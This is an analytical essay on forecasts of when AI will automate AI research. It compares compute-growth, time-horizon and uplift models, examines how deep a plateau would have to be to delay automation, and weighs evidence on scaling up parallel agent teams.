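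Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it down. Progress would hit a wall only if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, researchers made no breakthrough in model design, and companies found nothing new worth scaling up. The predicted dates change most if improvements quickly get harder to find or if automation needs very large gains in effective compute, but either one alone usually leaves the median before 2036.

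In Kwa's model, automating 99% of research tasks multiplies labour by 100 but research effort by only about 1.6 to 5, because labour has a small weight (α between about 0.1 and 0.35). Most of the growth in research output in his simulations comes from compute. AI could therefore automate nearly all research tasks in 2032 without the feedback loop sustaining itself.

METR's later findings at Anthropic fit this model poorly. Even at the highest weight Kwa gives labour, AI would have to do about 78% of research tasks to make research 1.7 times as fast. He put the share at 25–50% in January 2026. The share may have risen very quickly, labour may matter more than he assumed, or METR may have credited AI with too much of the speedup. Kwa describes his parameters as educated guesses and spent only about 15 hours on the work. He also couldn't usefully test the model on older data, because AI automated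 very little research before 2025.

### How one parameter can move a forecast by 21 years

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a much more detailed model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that fully automates coding. To qualify, it must be good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a much harder test than writing and running the code for one experiment. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher. The third stage covers what happens after AI has fully automated AI research.

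The model includes compute for both training and experiments, but in most simulations software contributes more to progress than training compute does. The project expects slower growth in compute and human labour than it assumed for *AI 2027*, which delays a superhuman coder by about a year. Treating experiment compute as a limit on research adds about another year to the delay, and a weaker effect from early automation adds two more.

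The assumed shape of the time-horizon curve has a much larger effect. The project usually assumes that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before, because people can handle tasks of any length, so an AI that outperforms them at every length must have an unlimited horizon. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026 grows to a year in April 2028 and becomes infinite in July 2029. If each later doubling takes 10% more time instead, the horizon reaches a year in December 2030.

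Kwa criticises the model for being so sensitive to this number, which in his analysis could by itself move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate it well. The project's own results show a similar but smaller sensitivity. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a plain exponential moved the date from 2029 to 2034, though a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030.

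The target is also uncertain, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years of work to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

In August, the AI Futures Project responded to these weaknesses by basing its forecast mainly on the uplift among a company's software engineers, along with revenue and time horizons. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and ends around May 2028. His lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04x,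 which moves the date to about April 2030.

Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that matched their existing views.

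### Why the forecast moved to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecast because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

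Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. METR's estimates imply a speedup of about that size. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold AI speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
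| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research is | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The first method gives later dates if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies AI's effect has grown more slowly. The other methods in the table mostly leave out further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late.

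The results agree less strongly than the table suggests, because they draw on overlapping evidence from one company, including staff surveys and ratings by Anthropic's own models. Keeping only the fastest simulations also treats METR's very uncertain estimate as a fact. A surprising and noisy measurement should shift the forecast only partway toward those simulations if the model was reasonable in August, and if the model was badly wrong, there is no clear reason to trust its fastest 4% of simulations.

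Still, a large change in the forecast seems justified. Like the project's forecasters, Greenblatt underestimated the speedup. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected it to be only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### Where forecasters stand

Forecasters also disagree because they predict different things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has predicted when AI will build its own successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz predicts the same milestone as Lifland and colleagues, a superhuman researcher.

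| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model for METR | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Fully automated coding | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Fully automated coding | mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in all desk jobs | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
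| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor alone | about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The experts' date of 2050 is consistent with the earlier dates, because AI could do machine-learning research long before it could do every desk job. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

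Toby Ord expects AI progress to show "appreciable slowing in 2027+", earlier than most estimates of when compute growth will fall. If the doubling time for task length rose from four to eight months in January 2027, AI would reach 80% success on one-month benchmark tasks in March 2029 instead of February 2028, and on one-year tasks in July 2031 instead of April 2029. A slowdown that early would come before almost every research date in the table, though AI would still become able to do useful machine-learning research within a few years.

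At least one forecast of a slowdown also looks wrong so far. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate. The slowdown had not appeared in the main capability measures by late 2026, although his two years are not yet up.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do machine-learning research are unstable. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its forecast for fully automated coding moved three to five years later. After METR's assessment, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Revisions of this size are larger than the gap between his new date and a slowdown in compute around 2029, so another one could put the slowdown first.

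Mowshowitz thinks some people overreacted to METR's assessment after ignoring what the companies had already said about their pace. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause.

### The assumptions that decide the order

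In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute growth slows while a target is still far enough away, progress levels off before AI reaches it, because nothing else in the model can replace the missing compute. If AI labour can replace some of it, the same slowdown causes a shorter delay. Which comes first therefore depends on how well labour substitutes for experiment compute, and past data provide little evidence about that.

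In Kwa's model, growth in inputs slows in 2029, and AI automates nearly all research about three years later. This result depends on more effective compute automating the last research tasks as it did the earlier ones. If AI could automate only 80% of tasks because it could not choose good research questions, the remaining tasks would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), however good AI became at the others. Progress would then depend on the supply of people and chips, which would be growing more slowly by 2030.

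Lifland and colleagues reverse Kwa's order, forecasting that research will be fully automated in 2027 and that any slowdown in inputs will come afterwards. Their earliest date depends on how good AI's research taste is now. In the median simulation that matches METR's speedup, AI's research taste already equalled a median researcher's in September 2026. In preliminary results from the Australian organisation P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cited in August, Claude Opus 5 performed as well as human experts on research tasks that a program can check. But METR's staff found no useful ideas among the evaluations that models designed for them, and agents have repeatedly failed to do good open-ended research.

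These results may both be right, since P-Zero Research tested judgement on questions with checkable answers, and choices of research direction rarely have such answers. If AI's taste on open questions is well below that of a median researcher, the forecast for 2027 is probably too early. A two-year delay would move the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to 2029, when slower growth in compute could begin to delay it further.

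## How deep and how long a plateau would have to be

A plateau that comes before AI can do research might delay the feedback loop by a few months or by decades, depending on the level of ability at which the plateau starts, how far the yearly rate of progress falls, and how long the lower rate lasts. AI already measurably speeds up research at Anthropic, so this section counts AI as able to do research only once it can work as a directed researcher, turning an open question into useful results.

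Suppose an AI system needs 100 times the effective compute of the models that exist when the slowdown begins to work as a directed researcher. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the efficiency of methods grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and AI reaches the threshold in 1.7 years. The table shows how long it takes at slower growth rates and when the required increase is larger or smaller than 100-fold.

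| Yearly growth | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| Compute 1.4x, algorithms 3x | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Compute 1.4x, algorithms 1.5x | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 12.4 years |
| Compute 1.4x, algorithms stop improving | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 27.4 years |

Some of these rates come from data. Fivefold growth in compute is close to the 4.8-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for leading models. Threefold progress in algorithms is close to an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Forethought, that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% range of roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use is about sixfold. Compute per dollar has improved about 1.4-fold a year, but the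 halt in spending growth in the table is an assumption. The figure of 1.5x for algorithms is a guess at how much a shortage of new chips would slow research.

The gaps are made up too, because nobody knows how far away a directed researcher is. In Kwa's model, the gap between automating half of AI research tasks and automating 99% would take two and a half to seven years to close at 15x a year, and nine to 26 years at 2.1x, the rate in the third row.

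A plateau delays the threshold less if it ends early. At 2.1x a year, effective compute doubles about once a year instead of almost four times, so each year of the plateau postpones the threshold by about nine months. With the 100-fold gap, a three-year plateau of this depth would delay the threshold by 2.2 years. A permanent one would delay it by only 4.5 years, because AI would still reach the threshold at the slower pace.

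If the gap is 100-fold, growth in effective compute would have to fall below about 1.24-fold a year to postpone the threshold by 20 years. The historical decline in chip prices is enough to provide faster growth than that on its own. A delay of decades therefore requires a much larger gap, an end to falling chip prices, a collapse in spending, or an obstacle that more effective compute does not overcome.

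### What Nesov's 2050 estimate assumes

*Slowdown After 2028*, by Nesov, estimates that the next 2,000-fold increase in raw training compute would take until about 2050. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, would grow that much sooner. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would take a little over five years from the start of the slowdown. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take about ten.

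The estimate also depends on revenue. Nesov assumes that AI does not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, so companies can't keep increasing their spending, but he also assumes they don't reduce it. If investors lost patience and companies halved their budgets for training systems, they would lose about two years of progress from cheaper chips. If AI earned far more than he assumes, the slowdown would come later or be milder.

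Nesov thinks AI could take decades to reach crucial abilities, but only if reinforcement learning fails to create new abilities that are general enough and models at the scale of 2030 remain too weak even with better software tools around them. He adds that growth in compute after 2030 would help pretraining less than the same growth did this decade, because companies would have little new human-written text.

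### Just below, at and just above the threshold

If models leveled off just below the threshold and needed three times as much effective compute to reach it, cheaper chips alone would provide that in a little over three years. If people also made algorithms 1.5 times as efficient each year, the wait would be about 18 months. Wider deployment could shorten it further, because customers would pay for systems that do most of a researcher's coding and analysis, and developers could spend the revenue on larger training runs.

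The plateau could last much longer if the missing ability is research taste. Cheaper chips would then let a company run more agents that make the same poor choices, and progress would still depend on people's decisions. Deployment might help a little by producing records of which projects worked. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, predicts a plateau of this kind, in which generative AI levels off well short of superhuman ability and rapid progress resumes only when researchers find ways to add abilities such as memory and iterative exploration.

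If models level off exactly at the threshold, they can do research about as well as the people a company might hire, and the price of running them becomes the main limit. Lovely, in Obsolete, compares this situation to cultured meat, which is real meat but at first costs orders of magnitude more than conventional meat. He thinks companies would have a far greater financial incentive to make AI researchers cheaper than to make cultured meat cheaper.

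If an AI system costs ten times as much as a human researcher, cheaper chips alone would take almost seven years to close the gap. Better software could close it much sooner. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the number of tokens a dollar buys, at a given level of performance, doubled about every 3.6 months after November 2021, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Forethought attributes most of this increase to software, although it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Human researchers could keep finding software savings even if the best models stopped getting better.

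The stock of chips also matters in this case, because if companies have little spare computing power when AI first matches human researchers, they can run few copies and the loop starts slowly. Lovely points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once gave this slower start as a reason to build such a system early. Wider deployment makes the loop start faster, because companies can also run AI researchers in the data centres they built to serve customers.

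If models level off just above the threshold, AI systems do research slightly better or more cheaply than people. If each gain then led to a further gain half as large, this loop would double the growth rate that outside inputs provide, from 2.1x a year to 4.4x. Models would soon improve again unless the AI systems lacked something they couldn't make themselves, such as chips for experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes two outcomes as plausible: progress might go twice as fast for several years, or research by AI might only keep the existing pace going a bit longer, as a very expensive new way of printing circuits did for computer chips.

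### Whether more copies can replace a better model

A company whose models had stopped improving could still run more copies of them. In October 2026, Naam argued that this helps little with hard problems. He compares several kinds of diminishing returns. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling output takes four times as many agents. If it grows with the number of agents raised to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams shows returns that are logarithmic or worse.

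If he is right, adding agents can't sustain the feedback loop when each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. Chan and colleagues instead assume that doubling research labour speeds up software improvement about 2.6-fold. Naam contrasts this with OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 60%. That comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the agents' ideas, because experiments also need chips, and better-chosen experiments could be worth more.

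Experiments mostly support Naam on tasks that a program can score. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 tasks, including writing fast chip code, formalising a mathematical proof and exploiting a browser. Each agent ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours, and a program kept the best result. Fifty agents working separately achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved.

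Statistics explains why the gains shrink. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts will on average score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The best of 100 attempts is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 4.3 above, and the best of a million is 5.3 above. A better model that raised the average score by 2.2 standard deviations would therefore help as much as going from 100 copies to a million. The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which real scores often don't, but it correctly predicted on nine of the 12 tasks whether small teams would beat separate agents. It also assumes that attempts are independent, and a million copies may all miss the same idea if they share a blind spot.

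Agents can do better by working together, at least up to a point. On average, ten teams of ten that shared notes scored 27% higher than 100 separate agents. On the formal proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. But a single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared the two. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern with older models, in which performance rose with the number of agents, peaked and then fell as coordination became harder.

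Giving agents more time barely raised their scores on the one task where Wang and colleagues tested it, classifying points in a network. Agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for six hours, at the same cost as one agent working for 12, scored 5.4 points more than a single agent.

AI agents may plateau partly because they stick to their earlier ideas. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks but did no better on the fourth, which involved training a small language model. Agents that could communicate improved by only 1.4% when they kept their old sessions and made 30 more proposals each. On one task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their sessions ended 15% ahead of agents working in parallel. Some of the plateau therefore comes from how people organise the agents,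 which a company could fix without a better model.

Teams of small models can also sometimes match a larger one. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, Wang and colleagues could run several teams of a smaller model, and these teams won on four of eight tasks. This is evidence that a company could get past a plateau by running more copies, but only where a program can pick out the best attempt. In the shadow evaluation, nobody had a program that could judge whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

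The evidence on stronger models is mixed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten produced most of the gain. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than ten or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. In a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, however, teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and only a team could finish one of the tasks.

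Even if adding agents only saves time, it could speed up AI research, because a better model that arrives sooner can start work on its successor sooner. Ord estimates that for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, λ, the exponent that measures how much extra effort helps, is between 0.5 and 0.7, which is similar to estimates for human teams. With those values, 10,000 agents would work 100 to 630 times as fast as one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that in the usual models of research, any amount of effort can contribute at once, whereas the methods for dividing up work may limit how much is useful. Those methods can improve, but a company that automates research won't necessarily have better ones right away.

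### What the mathematics results show

The best-known evidence for large groups of agents comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down and had been open for roughly 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a written proof and a version in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. According to Naam, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once during an 88-hour run.

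The solution is probably correct, but the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper, as a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in October (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the code does describe a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

It is much less clear that the problem needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI's Noam Brown said he had no evidence that it did, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. The company hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He gave most of the credit to the strength of the unreleased model. OpenAI's October results support his view. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics using an average of three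 hours of Pro-level computation per problem.

Other recent results are also stronger evidence about better models than about larger groups. A committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically consistent. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem but did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The proof settles only the first half of the official problem.

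In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. Reports on the proof's status conflict. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it, but the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the code states the real problem.

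Mathematics is also an unusually good field for large numbers of agents. Lean rejects a wrong proof at once, so thousands of failed attempts waste only computing power. Machine-learning research often has no such check, for example when a company must choose between two training methods for a model it can afford to train only once.

### Whether the computing costs too much

Ord doubts that paying for more computation is a practical way to keep AI progress going. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a relation in which every halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. His example is a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model, which needed a great deal of computation for a puzzle his ten-year-old child could solve. He thinks hiring a person to do it would have cost less than $5. Partly for such reasons, he puts less weight than many forecasters on an early explosion.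 He told Wiblin (2026) in July that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause one, and that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives a more encouraging example, in which a group of Claude agents did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own research test. The group used 3.75 times as many tokens, which explains much of the gain. This example is compatible with Ord's, because the first few multiplications of compute usually bring the largest gains. A company can therefore make good use of ten agents even if running ten thousand would waste money.

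The price of one answer also matters less in research than in puzzle-solving, because a company can use a discovery many times. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a factory that spends $10 million a year on production and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the factory needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. An AI company that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $30 million a year from the same improvement and recover the $5 million in two months. The largest companies can therefore afford AI research that costs far more than human research, as long as it finds improvements that people would have missed or found later.

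High costs are more likely to limit how many problems AI systems can work on than to prevent their use in research altogether. But these costs could still keep a model whose abilities have levelled off from starting a strong feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If each improvement takes ten times as much computation to find as the last, a tenfold fall in the price of computing makes only one more improvement affordable.

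### How far software could go after automation

If the plateau comes after the threshold, the loop has already started, and the plateau determines where it ends. In the scenario that Forethought studies, the stock of chips stays fixed and AI improves only its own software, so progress must end when the software is as efficient as it can be on those chips. The further the software starts from that limit, the larger the jump can be.

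Past progress gives only a rough idea of how much further efficiency could improve. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance by a factor of 44. Forethought also cites single improvements made after pretraining that often helped as much in a particular area as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about 100-fold. These gains show that early methods were very wasteful, but we can't infer from them how wasteful present methods are.

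Some other kinds of software have stopped improving. Forethought cites a study of how the performance of algorithms on very large datasets changed over several decades. Close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. AI has so far improved like the faster families, though some parts of it may stall while others improve.

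Human learning suggests that much better methods are possible. People become capable researchers after reading a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs. One commenter on Nesov's essay, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, objects that people take in huge amounts of sensory data before they learn to speak. The comparison therefore exaggerates the room for improvement.

If software still has room to become ten times as efficient when AI takes over the research, that improvement equals about ten months of progress at the 15x-a-year pace. A thousandfold improvement equals two and a half years, and a millionfold improvement about five. A feedback loop of AI improving AI could deliver these gains much faster, but it couldn't exceed them without additional chips.

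The limit has much less effect on whether the loop begins. In the equation for growth with a ceiling, software at a thousandth of the limit grows at 99.9% of the rate it would have without one, so a company would hardly notice the difference at the start. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The limit matters at the start only if software is already close to it when AI takes over the research, and then there would be little left to gain.

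Progress would also continue after software reached its limit, because companies would still be adding chips. Forethought expects the chip supply to keep growing while AI improves its software, and automated researchers could help design better chips. If software had reached its limit and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would take almost seven years to grow tenfold. That would be a deep plateau by today's standards, but it would come after AI had started doing the research.
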